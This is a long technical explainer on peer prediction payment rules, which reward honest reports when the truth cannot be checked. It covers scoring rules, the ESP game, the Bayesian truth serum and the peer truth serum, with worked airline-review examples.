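# Peer prediction and the peer truth serum, and their use in machine learning

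## The problem of paying for answers that cannot be checked

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for collecting information that nobody can check against the truth. A person or a program reports what it observed, and the payment depends on how that report relates to the reports of others. The aim is for honest reports to earn the most even though the payer never learns the right answer. Economists and computer scientists have proposed such rules since 2004, but they have published far more theorems about them than tests of them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of these rules and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

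Product reviews show why a rule for paying for answers that cannot be checked would be useful. Review sites usually pay nothing, and the people who write anyway tend to be angry or want to raise a product's reputation. Faltings's 2023 survey, *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, describes the resulting distribution of ratings as U-shaped, with few from the average customer. A site could pay to get reviews from average customers, but some people would then write for the money, and the site cannot check whether a hotel room was noisy for the person who slept in it.

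*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses the example of buying labels for medical images when no pathology result exists to check them against. An annotator can produce a label by studying the scan or by glancing at it. If studying takes any more effort and the fee is flat, a purely self-interested annotator will only glance. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes the same risk in online surveys, where a reward can attract people who answer many questions without trying to be accurate.

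In federated learning, several parties train one model together without sharing their data. Each client computes an update to the model from its own records, such as medical or credit records, and sends only the update. Free-riding is a known problem because a client can send an update that took little work to produce and still benefit from the finished model. The organiser receives only a long list of numbers and, by design, cannot inspect the client's records.

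### Signals, reports and beliefs

In all of these cases, the *center* is the party that collects reports and pays for them. An *agent* is a person, program or organisation that observes something and reports it. The agent's *signal* is what it privately observes (a bad night in a hotel, a shadow that looks benign, a set of patient records), and its *report* is what it sends to the center. A *peer* is another agent whose report the center uses to score the first agent's report.

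An agent also has a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to what other agents will observe before it observes anything itself. Its own signal then changes the prior into a *posterior*, written Pr[y | x], which is the probability that a peer has signal y given that this agent has signal x. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) assumes that agents share the prior but may update it differently, since one traveller infers more from a bad flight than another.

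An honest report states the signal, and it may still be wrong. A radiologist who takes a malignant shadow for a benign one and writes "benign" has reported honestly. One who writes "benign" without looking has not, even if the scan happens to be benign. The payment rules act on honesty, and correctness has to come from somewhere else, usually from large numbers. As Faltings and colleagues point out, the frequencies of honest reports converge to the true distribution of signals. That helps if errors are scattered. If every radiologist misreads the same kind of shadow, the honest reports converge on the misreading. (For a hotel there may be no correct rating at all, and then the distribution of experiences is what the center wanted in the first place.)

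Most results in the field concern a *truthful equilibrium*, where no agent gains by lying as long as the others are honest. This gives an agent no reason to be honest when the others lie, and worse equilibria can exist alongside it. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) notes that even a flat fee has a truthful equilibrium, because a lie gains nothing. Designers therefore usually want a strict version, in which an agent who lies earns less. The center can then scale up the payments until the difference compensates the agent for the effort of looking.

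### Scoring a forecast when the outcome becomes known

When the true outcome is later known, a good way to pay for probability forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*, under which the payment is highest on average when forecasters state their true beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

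The logarithmic rule, which dates back at least to a paper by Good in 1952, is the one that matters most for peer prediction. Suppose an agent believes that outcome x has probability q(x) but states p(x). When x occurs, the rule pays C + ln p(x), where C is a constant that sets the general level of pay. The agent expects to earn the average of this over its own beliefs q. Subtract that from what an honest forecast would earn, and the constant drops out:

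$$\sum_x q(x)\,[C+\ln q(x)]-\sum_x q(x)\,[C+\ln p(x)]=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over q gives Σ q(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) = 0, and the divergence is the negative of the first sum. The agent's expected loss from misreporting is therefore the divergence between its belief and its report, which is zero only when the two are the same.

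A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 earns C − 0.611 on average by reporting it honestly. Overstating it as 0.9 lowers the average to C − 0.765, and understating it as 0.5 lowers it to C − 0.693.

Some plausible rules lack this property, such as paying the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened. The same forecaster would expect to earn 0.58 by stating a 0.7 chance of rain and 0.7 by claiming that rain is certain, so the rule encourages exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that this linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

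Under a strictly proper rule, honesty is a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever others report), at least for agents who care about average payment and not about risk. Forecasting platforms routinely use such rules. Good Judgment Open scores with Brier's rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule. Lehmann concludes that a center should not use peer-based rules where it can verify the truth, because they turn a forecast into a game between respondents.

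But the center cannot compute the payment until it learns the outcome. In theory, a chance of learning it is enough. If experts forecast which of ten studies will replicate, and someone might repeat one of them, the incentive remains, though it is weaker. The method fails entirely when nobody can observe the outcome, such as the effect of a policy that the government did not adopt. It also fails when an adviser estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt next quarter. The adviser can collect a later payment only if the firm survives, so, as Lehmann notes, the adviser does best to put the risk at zero. Reviews, labels not confirmed by pathology and private training data all lack a usable outcome.

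### Output agreement and the ESP game

If there will be no outcome to score a report against, another agent's report might serve instead. The simplest such rule is *output agreement*, which pays a fixed sum when two reports match and nothing when they differ. Its best-known use is the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish presented in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), when computer vision had no general way to label images.

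The game paired strangers at random over the internet and showed both the same image. They could not communicate. Each typed words until both had typed the same one, then both scored points and moved on to the next image. Players knew only that they had to type the same string as their partner. The image was all the two had in common, so describing it was the easiest way to match, though nobody had asked them to.

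In four months of 2003, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Fifteen raters who had never played looked at six labels for each of twenty images, and on average they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who could not see it. The twenty images were chosen from those that already had more than five labels, so they may have been easier to label than most. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran it as Google Image Labeler until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

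Under output agreement, an agent that has seen x and thinks its peer is honest expects a report of y to earn the fixed sum multiplied by Pr[y | x]. Its best report is therefore the signal its peer most probably has. Faltings and colleagues prove from this that output agreement has a truthful equilibrium if every agent considers its own signal the most likely one for a peer. This is a fair assumption for two people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same hour. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) states a similar condition for crowds: the rule can elicit truthful answers when the majority holds the correct one.

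The assumption is doubtful even for images. In an example from Lehmann, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that output agreement can reliably obtain only common knowledge, meaning things that both players know, know each other to know, and so on. Consistent with this, *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) reports that ESP players tended to give the most common tags even when these described the image poorly.

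Von Ahn and Dabbish had partly addressed this problem by making a word taboo for an image once a pair had agreed on it, which pushed later pairs towards more specific words. They also worried that players might agree through a popular website to type "a" for every image, which the later literature calls an uninformative equilibrium. According to *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014), Google's version rewarded players in inverse proportion to how common the agreed tag was. The peer truth serum uses the same kind of scaling.

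### The customer with a bad experience

"Lynx" is vague, but it is true. With reviews, output agreement can reward a plain falsehood. Faltings gives the case of an airline with an excellent reputation and a passenger whose plane was eight hours late and whose baggage was lost. To put numbers on it, suppose that the experiences of two randomly chosen passengers have these joint probabilities:

| | Second passenger: good | Second passenger: bad | Total |
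|---|---|---|---|
| First passenger: good | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| First passenger: bad | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Nine passengers in ten have a good flight, so the prior is 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "bad". If a passenger has just had a bad flight, the probability that a peer had a good one is 0.07/0.10 = 0.7, and the probability that the peer had a bad one is 0.3. If the peer reports honestly and a match pays 1, the passenger earns 0.3 on average by telling the truth and 0.7 by lying.

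The passenger's beliefs are rational, because one bad flight is weak evidence against a long record and most other people probably did fly in comfort. A passenger with a good flight expects a match with probability 0.83/0.90, about 0.92, and also writes "good". So every review is "good", and the site shows a perfect record for an airline that gives one passenger in ten a bad flight. Once everybody writes "good", each passenger is certain to be paid and has no reason to change.

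### Correlation in place of verification

The bad flight raised the passenger's estimate of the probability that a peer will report a bad flight from 0.1 to 0.3, but it did not persuade the passenger that most others had one too. A good flight lowers the estimate slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.08. A passenger who had a bad flight and one who had a good flight therefore expect different reports from the same peer, and the center can use that difference.

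If the peer is honest, a ticket that pays 1 when the peer reports "bad" would be worth 0.3 to the dissatisfied passenger and about 0.08 to the satisfied one. At a price of 0.2, only the dissatisfied passenger would want to buy it. If reporting "bad" counts as buying the ticket and reporting "good" counts as declining it, both passengers do better by reporting honestly, even though the center has verified nothing about either flight.

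Later mechanisms are more elaborate, but they also use correlation between signals in place of verification. This works only if agents' beliefs about their peers change with what they see, a condition called stochastic relevance. The condition fails if the four probabilities in the table are changed to 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. One passenger's flight then carries no information about another's, so both passengers value the ticket at 0.1, and no payment based on the peer's report can make one of them strictly prefer "bad" and the other strictly prefer "good".

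Faltings and Lehmann differ somewhat on how far the condition reaches. Faltings excludes personal data such as health or income, because agents who report on themselves do not observe a common phenomenon, but makes an exception when each agent reports several items that are correlated with one another. Lehmann is more hopeful about self-reports. In a drug trial, for example, one participant's side effects are a noisy signal of the drug's effects on everyone, so they help predict what others will report.

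Correlation alone is also not quite enough. The price of 0.2 works because it lies between 0.08 and 0.3, and the center has to know this. Suppose one passenger expected a terrible airline and had a good flight, while another expected an excellent one and had a bad flight. Both might now put the probability of a bad report from a peer at 0.3. A rule based only on their reports gives both the same expected payment for any given report, so it cannot make both strictly prefer the truth. Faltings and colleagues use pairs like this to prove that no rule collecting only the signal can have a strict truthful equilibrium for all possible priors. Waggoner and Chen show that even if the center can ask for any kind of report, including beliefs, no mechanism without verification can guarantee strict honesty unless there are restrictions on how information is spread among the agents. A designer therefore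 has to assume something about what agents know and believe, and the first mechanisms made strong assumptions.

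## The first mechanisms: peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, 2004–2013

In the airline example, a ticket at the right price separated honest reviews from dishonest ones, but the center had to know that price. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) showed how to compute suitable payments from a statistical model of the product. The paper appeared in *Management Science* in 2005, and its name for the method, peer prediction, later came to mean the whole family of payment rules.

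### Scoring the belief behind a report

The method assumes that a product has one of several types, and that each type produces good and bad experiences at its own rate. Suppose that 5% of an airline's flights are bad if the airline is sound and 50% are bad if it is in trouble, and that the probability of trouble is 1/9. These numbers reproduce the earlier table of joint probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a bad flight raises the probability of trouble from 1/9 to 5/9. The probability that a peer also had a bad flight is then 5/9 × 0.5 + 4/9 × 0.05 = 0.3, as before.

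The center asks each passenger only for the signal, "good" or "bad". It then works out what someone with that signal would believe about a peer, and scores this belief as a forecast of what the peer actually reports. With the logarithmic rule, an agent who reports x while the peer reports y receives

$$C+\ln \Pr[y\mid x]$$

If C is 2.55, the lowest possible payment is zero, and the payments are:

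| | Peer reports good | Peer reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports good | 2.47 | 0 |
| Agent reports bad | 2.20 | 1.35 |

A passenger with a bad flight expects 0.7 × 2.20 + 0.3 × 1.35, about 1.94, from telling the truth and 1.73 from writing "good". A passenger with a good flight expects 2.28 from the truth and 2.13 from a lie. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, honesty earns more on average if the peer is honest and different signals lead to different beliefs. This is because an honest report makes the center score the agent's own belief, and no other forecast earns as much on average. The agent must trust the center's calculation but doesn't have to calculate anything.

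An agent who writes "bad" earns more when the peer writes "good" than when the peer also writes "bad", because the belief behind "bad" still gives a good flight a probability of 0.7. The rule therefore does not reward matching as such. The agent's incentive depends on the comparison within each column. Writing "bad" instead of "good" lowers the payment by 0.28 if the peer writes "good" and raises it by 1.35 if the peer writes "bad", so it raises the expected payment when the agent puts the probability of a bad report from the peer above 0.17. The center has in effect sold the earlier ticket at a price of 0.17, between the two passengers' valuations of 0.08 and 0.3.

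Miller and colleagues compensate agents for effort by scaling up the payments, which can be expensive. An agent who doesn't look does best to write "good", and looking first raises the average payment by only 0.02, because it changes the report one time in ten. If looking takes a dollar's worth of effort, the center must multiply the payments by more than 47, and a single review can then earn between $0 and about $117. With three or more agents, the center can recover the money by charging each agent the amount paid to another agent whose score they can't affect, but then agents earn nothing on average for their work.

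Reviews also tend to arrive one at a time. The center can update its model after each one and score every reviewer against the next, but the last reviewer has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The second-to-last reviewer then has no reliable peer, and the loss of incentive can spread back to the first reviewer. Miller and colleagues avoid this by holding back the last three reports and scoring them in a ring. With ten reviewers, the eighth is scored against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth.

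None of this rules out worse equilibria. If every passenger writes "good", each earns 2.47, while honesty by all averages 2.25.

### What the center has to know

The payments in the table come from a single set of beliefs. Miller and colleagues assume a *common prior*, meaning that all agents start with the same probabilities for the product's type and for the signals each type produces, and the center knows these too. A very loyal customer, whose beliefs differ from the common prior, might put the probability of a bad report from a peer at only 0.12 after a bad flight. That is below 0.17, so the customer does better to write "good". A customer who distrusts the airline might put the probability at 0.25 even after a good flight, and would do better to write "bad".

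Miller and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that agents could report any unusual beliefs along with their signals, preferably before trying the product. For ordinary cases they proposed estimating the prior from past ratings, for instance by sorting earlier products into nine groups by the share of users who had rated them highly (10%, 20% and so on up to 90%). Witkowski and Parkes point out in their 2012 conference paper, *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, that this is circular. If people rated the earlier products honestly without the mechanism, the center doesn't need it, and if they didn't, the center learns the wrong prior.

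Faltings writes that nobody has ever used the 2005 method in practice, because the center must know the agents' posteriors and these must be the same for everyone. Witkowski and Parkes had also found no application by 2012. All three would probably have heard of a serious deployment, though they had rival mechanisms to offer and it is hard to prove that a method has never been used.

The stated reason is slightly too strong. With two possible answers, the posteriors only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold, which leaves some room around 0.08 and 0.3, so they need not be identical. Witkowski and Parkes also mention a 2007 version by Jurca and Faltings that tolerates small differences in the prior but needs a larger budget. The harder problem is that the center cannot tell whether the differences are small.

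There may also be more mundane reasons. Many sites get feedback without paying for it. Miller and colleagues cite a 1999 sample from eBay in which users left feedback on more than half of transactions. They also expected agents to have trouble trusting the mechanism, since an honest agent can lose points through bad luck and few agents would check the mathematics themselves.

### The Bayesian truth serum

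Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which *Science* published in 2004, asks the agents for the missing beliefs. Each agent gives an *information report*, its own answer, and a *prediction report*, its estimate of the share of other agents who will give each answer. The agents must still have a common prior, but the center doesn't have to know it.

Let x̄ₖ be the share of other agents who give answer k, and ȳₖ the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. An agent who answers k and predicts the shares y₁, y₂ and so on receives

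$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}}+\underbrace{\sum_m \bar x_m\ln\frac{y_m}{\bar x_m}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

The prediction score is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares, so a perfect prediction earns zero, the highest possible score. The information score is positive when an answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the agents collectively predicted.

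Suppose very many of the airline's passengers respond, and all of them answer honestly. Those with a bad flight predict that 30% will write "bad", and those with a good flight predict 7.8%. If the airline is sound, 5% write "bad" against a mean prediction of 8.3%, so "bad" scores ln(0.05/0.083), or −0.51. If the airline is in trouble, 50% write "bad" against a mean prediction of 15.3%, so "bad" scores 1.19. "Good" scores 0.04 if the airline is sound and −0.47 if it is in trouble.

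A passenger who had a bad flight puts the probability of trouble at 5/9, and so expects an information score of 0.43 for answering truthfully and −0.24 for lying. A passenger who had a good flight expects 0.01 for answering truthfully and −0.40 for lying.

An agent's own experience is evidence about how common that experience is. A passenger who had a bad flight knows that most others lack this evidence, and so expects them to underestimate the number of bad flights. "Bad" can therefore be the answer most likely to be more common than predicted, even though the passenger expects only a minority to give it.

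Faltings adds that the scores of all agents sum to zero when the two parts have equal weight. Agents who collude on an uninformative answer therefore cannot all gain.

### Why honesty pays in a large population

The shortest proof, which Faltings credits to Kong and Schoenebeck (2019), uses the *data processing inequality*, the result that processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much information one variable contains about another. A blurred copy of a photograph, for example, contains no more information about the scene than the original.

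Let S be the agent's signal, R its report, Sⱼ the signal of a randomly chosen peer, and ω the true shares of all signals in the population. Suppose all other agents are honest and their signals are independent given ω. We can ignore the prediction score because the agent's answer does not affect it. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so we can consider one peer at a time.

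1. With very many honest reports, the share of agents who give answer R equals Pr[S = R | ω], and the peer predicts Pr[S = R | Sⱼ] for it. Bayes' rule turns the information score into a statement about ω:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr[S=R\mid\omega]}{\Pr[S=R\mid S_j]}=\ln\frac{\Pr[\omega\mid S=R,\,S_j]}{\Pr[\omega\mid S_j]}$$

2. The numerator on the right is a forecast of ω by someone who takes the report at face value, and the logarithm scores it. Since the logarithmic rule is proper, this forecast cannot do better on average than one that allows for the way the agent really chooses its reports. The agent's average score is therefore at most I(R; ω | Sⱼ), the information that the report adds about ω for someone who already knows the peer's signal.

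3. The agent produces R from S alone. By the data processing inequality, I(R; ω | Sⱼ) ≤ I(S; ω | Sⱼ).

4. An honest agent reaches both limits exactly, so no other way of reporting earns more.

Faltings's version goes directly from the score to the mutual information and leaves out step 2. That is exact if the agent's reports follow the same pattern as everyone else's, but it doesn't cover an agent who lies alone. Take a passenger who always swaps "good" and "bad". The swap destroys no information, since anyone who knew of it could undo it, and step 3 gives no reason to avoid it. The passenger loses money at step 2, because the center takes the report at face value. (If all passengers swap the two words, in their predictions as well, nobody loses anything. The proof cannot exclude a relabelling that everyone shares.)

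Step 1 holds only in the limit of infinitely many reports. Prelec stated that the result also holds for large enough finite groups, but the size needed depends on the prior, which the center doesn't know. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, a corrected version of a 2012 paper, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) give an example in which three agents report their experiences with a product and an agent can expect a higher score by lying. The product is high-quality with probability 0.7. Users have a good experience with probability 0.8 if the product is high-quality and 0.1 if it is poor. An agent with a good experience expects a total score of −0.45 from reporting it honestly and 0.30 from claiming a bad one.

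The cause is the small number of reports. The finite version of the serum scores the first agent against each of the others, leaving out both agents' answers, so only one report remains. The formula also adds a small correction to keep the share away from zero, so the share of "good" reports can only be 1/3 or 2/3. If the remaining agent reports "good", the share is 2/3, below the prediction of 0.764. If it reports "bad", the share is 1/3, below the prediction of 0.339. The honest answer "good" can therefore never be surprisingly common. The correction also distorts the prediction report, since the agent would score best by predicting 0.588 rather than its true belief of 0.764.

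According to Faltings, attempts to find a usable analysis for finite samples have failed, and such information-based mechanisms are interesting mainly for their elegant theory. John, Loewenstein and Prelec nevertheless used the serum to encourage truthful answers in a survey on questionable research practices. MIT's project page *Bayesian truth serum* lists applications to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting. Witkowski and Parkes cite Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) as showing that the serum is useful for quality control on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

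Such uses are only indirect evidence for the theorem. Respondents are unlikely to work out the formula, so their answers might change because they were told that honesty pays and not because of the payments. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by Nelson and Bessler (1989) in which people learned that truthfulness was their best response under a proper scoring rule, but those people had training and feedback, and people who answer a survey once have no comparable chance to learn.

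### Repairs for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes's robust serum works for any group of at least three agents, as long as there are only two possible answers. It collects the same two reports as the original. The prediction report earns a quadratic score (another proper scoring rule) against a third agent's answer. For the information report, the center takes a second agent's prediction yⱼ and moves it in the direction of the first agent's answer:

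$$y'=\begin{cases}y_j+\delta & \text{if the agent reports "bad"}\\ y_j-\delta & \text{if the agent reports "good"}\end{cases}\qquad \delta=\min(y_j,\,1-y_j)$$

Here y is the predicted probability of "bad". The center then scores this "shadow" forecast y′ against the third agent's answer, also with the quadratic rule. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes p and states y loses (p − y)² on average, so the agent wants the shadow forecast to be as close as possible to its own belief. Under the logarithmic rule, the closest forecast is not always the best one.

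Suppose the second passenger had a good flight and predicts 0.078. The first passenger can move the forecast to 0.156 by writing "bad" or to 0 by writing "good". Someone who knew of one good and one bad flight would put the probability of a third being bad at 0.229, which is closer to 0.156. Someone who knew of two good flights would put it at 0.065, which is closer to 0. The first passenger therefore does best by answering honestly, whether their own flight was good or bad.

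If the second passenger had a bad flight and predicts 0.3, the choice is between 0.6 and 0. The relevant belief is now 0.467 if the first passenger also had a bad flight and 0.229 if the first passenger had a good one, so the honest answer is again best. The first passenger doesn't know which case applies, but honesty is best in both. In general, the second agent's prediction is based on one signal, so it always lies between what the belief would be after one more good signal and what it would be after one more bad signal.

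The robust serum also keeps every score between 0 and 2, whereas in the original a prediction of 0 or 1 can bring an unlimited penalty. Because the robust serum needs only three agents, the center can score reviewers in groups of three and publish each group's answers before the next group arrives. Other equilibria remain, however, and the agents must still share a prior.

Moving a forecast up or down is not enough when there are three or more possible answers. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended the robust serum to such cases and examined what a designer has to assume when the center doesn't know the prior. Faltings explains that their version replaces the information score with the peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on a rarer answer. This required an assumption about how signals change beliefs. In *Incentives for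 Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2014) proposed a mechanism for small groups that doesn't need this assumption. It can also handle continuous measurements if the prior is smooth enough.

### Agents with different priors

Without a common prior, the direction in which an agent's belief moved reveals its signal, but the belief alone doesn't. The two passengers, for example, both arrived at a belief of 0.3 after opposite experiences.

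In Witkowski and Parkes's mechanism for agents with different priors, each agent therefore reports its belief twice, once before the experience and once after. The center infers a bad flight if the probability of a bad report rises, say from 0.1 to 0.3, and a good flight if it falls, say from 0.5 to 0.3. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score both of the agent's beliefs against the signal inferred for a peer. The signal inferred for the agent itself doesn't affect its own payment, so it has no reason to distort either belief. Priors can differ arbitrarily, and nobody needs to know anyone else's.

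The center must get the first report before the agent has a signal. This is possible for a travel site, which can ask at the time of booking and again after the stay, but not for an opinion pollster, whose respondents have already formed their opinions. The method also handles only two possible signals, and it requires two probability estimates, which is a lot to ask of someone reviewing a camera.

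A second version replaces the later estimate with a plain report of the signal. The center moves the agent's first estimate up or down by a fixed amount δ and scores the result with the quadratic rule. In its simplest form, this version gives the agent a reason to misstate the first estimate. An agent who believes p does best to state p(1 − δ) + δ/2, so with δ = 0.2 a passenger who believes 0.1 would state 0.18. But the distortion depends only on p and δ, so the center can apply it on the agent's behalf and the agent can state p honestly. The center does need to know a minimum for the gap between an agent's beliefs after a good signal and after a bad one, because honesty is guaranteed only if δ is at most twice that gap.

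## The peer truth serum, 2008–2017

The ticket in the airline example works at any price between the two passengers' posteriors, 0.08 and 0.3. The center doesn't know these posteriors, but the prior always lies between them because it is their average, weighted by how often each kind of flight happens: 0.9 × 0.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.1. A site that publishes its past reviews can therefore use the share of bad reviews as the price, as long as that share is close to what passengers believed before they flew.

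The *peer truth serum* (PTS) turns this into a payment rule. Boi Faltings, Radu Jurca and colleagues developed it over about ten years, mostly at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It is a *minimal mechanism*, meaning that agents report only their signals, not their beliefs about others.

### From a yes/no poll to a general rule

In *Incentives for Expressing Opinions in Online Polls*, Jurca and Faltings (2008) wanted to pay people for answering questions such as whether the US economy would enter a recession if interest rates stayed where they were. A prediction market cannot settle this question if the central bank then cuts rates. Existing peer prediction rules could pay for answers, but the center had to know the agents' beliefs, and allowing for errors in those beliefs raised the payments. In one example, allowing for an error of 0.02 raised the payments for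 a match from 1.3 and 0.7 to about 2.1 and 1.1.

Their poll displays the running share R of "yes" answers. An agent who matches a peer earns c(1 − R) for "yes" and cR for "no", where c is a constant, so the rarer answer pays more. Suppose people who think a recession is coming expect 70% of others to say "yes", and everyone else expects 60%. If the display shows 65%, both groups do best by answering honestly. If the poll opens at 50%, both do best by saying "yes", because both expect the share of "yes" answers to be higher than that.

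A "yes" can also push the displayed share past what everyone believes. The next agent then says "no", and the first agent earns nothing. Jurca and Faltings therefore let agents choose to wait for a later peer, who answers when the displayed share is again on the side that suits the agent's report.

*Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) extended the rule to any number of answers by paying 1/R for a match, where R is now the published share of the answer given. With two answers, the payments have the same ratio as under the 2008 rule. The name "peer truth serum" dates from 2012, when *Eliciting Truthful Measurements from a Community of Sensors* (Faltings, Li and Jurca) applied the rule to privately owned air-quality sensors, using the probabilities on a public pollution map as R.

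Faltings and colleagues gave the general form in 2017. If an agent reports r and its peer reports rr, the agent receives

$$\tau(r,rr,R)=f(rr)+\begin{cases}\dfrac{C}{R[r]} & \text{if } r=rr\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R is the *public distribution*, the published frequencies of past reports. C is a positive amount that may depend on R but not on the two reports. The term f(rr) depends only on the peer's report, so it changes how much the agent earns but not which report earns most.

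### Why honesty pays

The proof needs an assumption about how signals change beliefs, called the *self-predicting condition*. When an agent observes o, the probability it assigns to o must grow by a larger factor than the probability of any other answer y:

$$\frac{\Pr[o\mid o]}{\Pr[o]}>\frac{\Pr[y\mid o]}{\Pr[y]}$$

After a bad flight, the probability of a bad report from a peer rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a factor of 3, while the probability of a good report falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a factor of 0.78, so the condition holds. The condition doesn't require "bad" to become the more likely answer, whereas output agreement does. With only two possible answers, the condition holds whenever an observation makes the same observation by a peer more likely.

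Now suppose that the peer is honest. An agent who observes o and reports y has a probability Pr[y | o] of a match, so apart from f it expects to earn

$$\Pr[y\mid o]\cdot\frac{C}{R[y]}$$

If R equals the agent's prior, the expected payment is C times the factor by which the agent's probability of y has grown. Under the self-predicting condition, this factor is largest for y = o, so honest reporting earns the most. Agents can differ in how strongly they update on their observations, and the center doesn't need to know how they update.

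For the airline, with R = (0.9 good, 0.1 bad), C = 1 and f = 0, the expected payments are:

| | Writes "good" | Writes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| After a good flight | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| After a bad flight | 0.78 | 3.00 |

Under output agreement, a passenger who had a bad flight had an expected reward of 0.3 for telling the truth and 0.7 for lying. Dividing the reward by R makes telling the truth the better choice. A match on "bad" is still less likely than a match on "good", but it earns 10 instead of 1.11.

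The self-predicting condition can fail when there are more than two answers. Suppose a sensor owner measures "high" pollution, and this raises the owner's estimate of the probability that a peer reports "high" from 0.2 to 0.5, and that a peer reports "extreme" from 0.01 to 0.03. The first probability grows by a factor of 2.5 and the second by a factor of 3, so the owner expects a higher reward for reporting "extreme".

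### How far R can be off

If the site's record shows 40% bad reviews while passengers still have a prior of 10%, a passenger who had a bad flight expects a reward of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for writing "bad" and 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for writing "good". If the record instead shows only 5% bad reviews, a passenger who had a good flight expects 0.97 for writing "good" and 1.56 for writing "bad".

Faltings and colleagues derive a tolerance within which honesty still pays. Suppose that each share in R differs from the agent's prior by at most a fraction ρ. In the worst case for honesty, R overstates the true observation o by this fraction and understates the alternative y by as much. Honesty then still pays if

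$$\frac{\Pr[o\mid o]}{\Pr[o]}\cdot\frac{\Pr[y]}{\Pr[y\mid o]}>\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The left-hand side compares the two growth factors in the self-predicting condition. The gap δ is the amount by which it exceeds 1, for whichever o and y make it smallest. (The 2017 paper defines δ this way but inverts one of the ratios in its proof.) Solving 1 + δ > (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for ρ gives

$$\rho<\frac{\delta}{2+\delta}$$

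For the airline, the left-hand side is 3.00/0.78 = 3.86 after a bad flight and 1.02/0.78 = 1.32 after a good one. The smaller value gives δ = 0.32 and a tolerance of about 0.14, so honest reporting is certain to have a higher expected reward than lying if R[bad] is between 0.086 and 0.114.

The bound is cautious because it allows both shares to be wrong by the full 14%. When the share of bad reviews is 14% too high, the share of good reviews is only about 1.5% too low. The earlier ticket shows that honesty pays for any R[bad] between 0.078 and 0.3.

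### Lies that correct the record

When R[bad] is 0.4, passengers with good flights also do best to write "good". All new reviewers therefore write "good", and the published share of bad reviews falls. If the record starts with 100 reviews, the share drops below 0.3 after 34 new ones, and passengers then do best to report honestly again.

Faltings and colleagues call this *helpful* reporting. Agents are honest when R is close to their prior, and when they lie, they never give an answer whose share in R is already above its probability in their prior. Their lies therefore move R towards their prior.

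This improves R only if the agents know more than R already shows. The convergence result therefore requires *informed* priors, meaning that if the agents' prior for an answer is above its share in R, the true share must not be below it, and vice versa. For example, if R has 40% bad reviews and passengers think that is too many, the true share must not be above 40%.

Let Q be the true distribution of signals, and suppose some answer has a larger share in R than in Q. Agents with informed priors don't think its share in R is too low, so nobody gives this answer falsely. It makes up at most its true share of new reports, and the excess in R shrinks as reports accumulate. Because the shares in R and Q both add up to 1, if one answer's share in R is too low, another's must be too high. R therefore converges to Q even though some reports along the way are false.

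The agents' priors have to stay informed as R changes. If 10% of flights are bad and passengers expect 20%, their prior is informed while R[bad] is 0.4 but not once R[bad] falls to 0.15. Faltings and colleagues expect agents to learn from the record and to adopt R as their prior once it contains many reports.

The center learns from false reports of this kind what agents believed beforehand, but nothing about what they have just observed. Agents don't need to observe anything if they will all give the same answer regardless. Faltings and colleagues accept this in their own equilibrium, where agents who find R too far from their prior all report the first understated answer in, say, alphabetical order. The center still pays for these reports. At R[bad] = 0.4, a passenger who writes "good" is certain of a match and earns 1.67. In 2008 Jurca and Faltings saw higher payments early in a poll as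 a good way to attract participants. By 2011 they also listed slow convergence as a disadvantage, because agents learn about others' signals only from the honest rounds.

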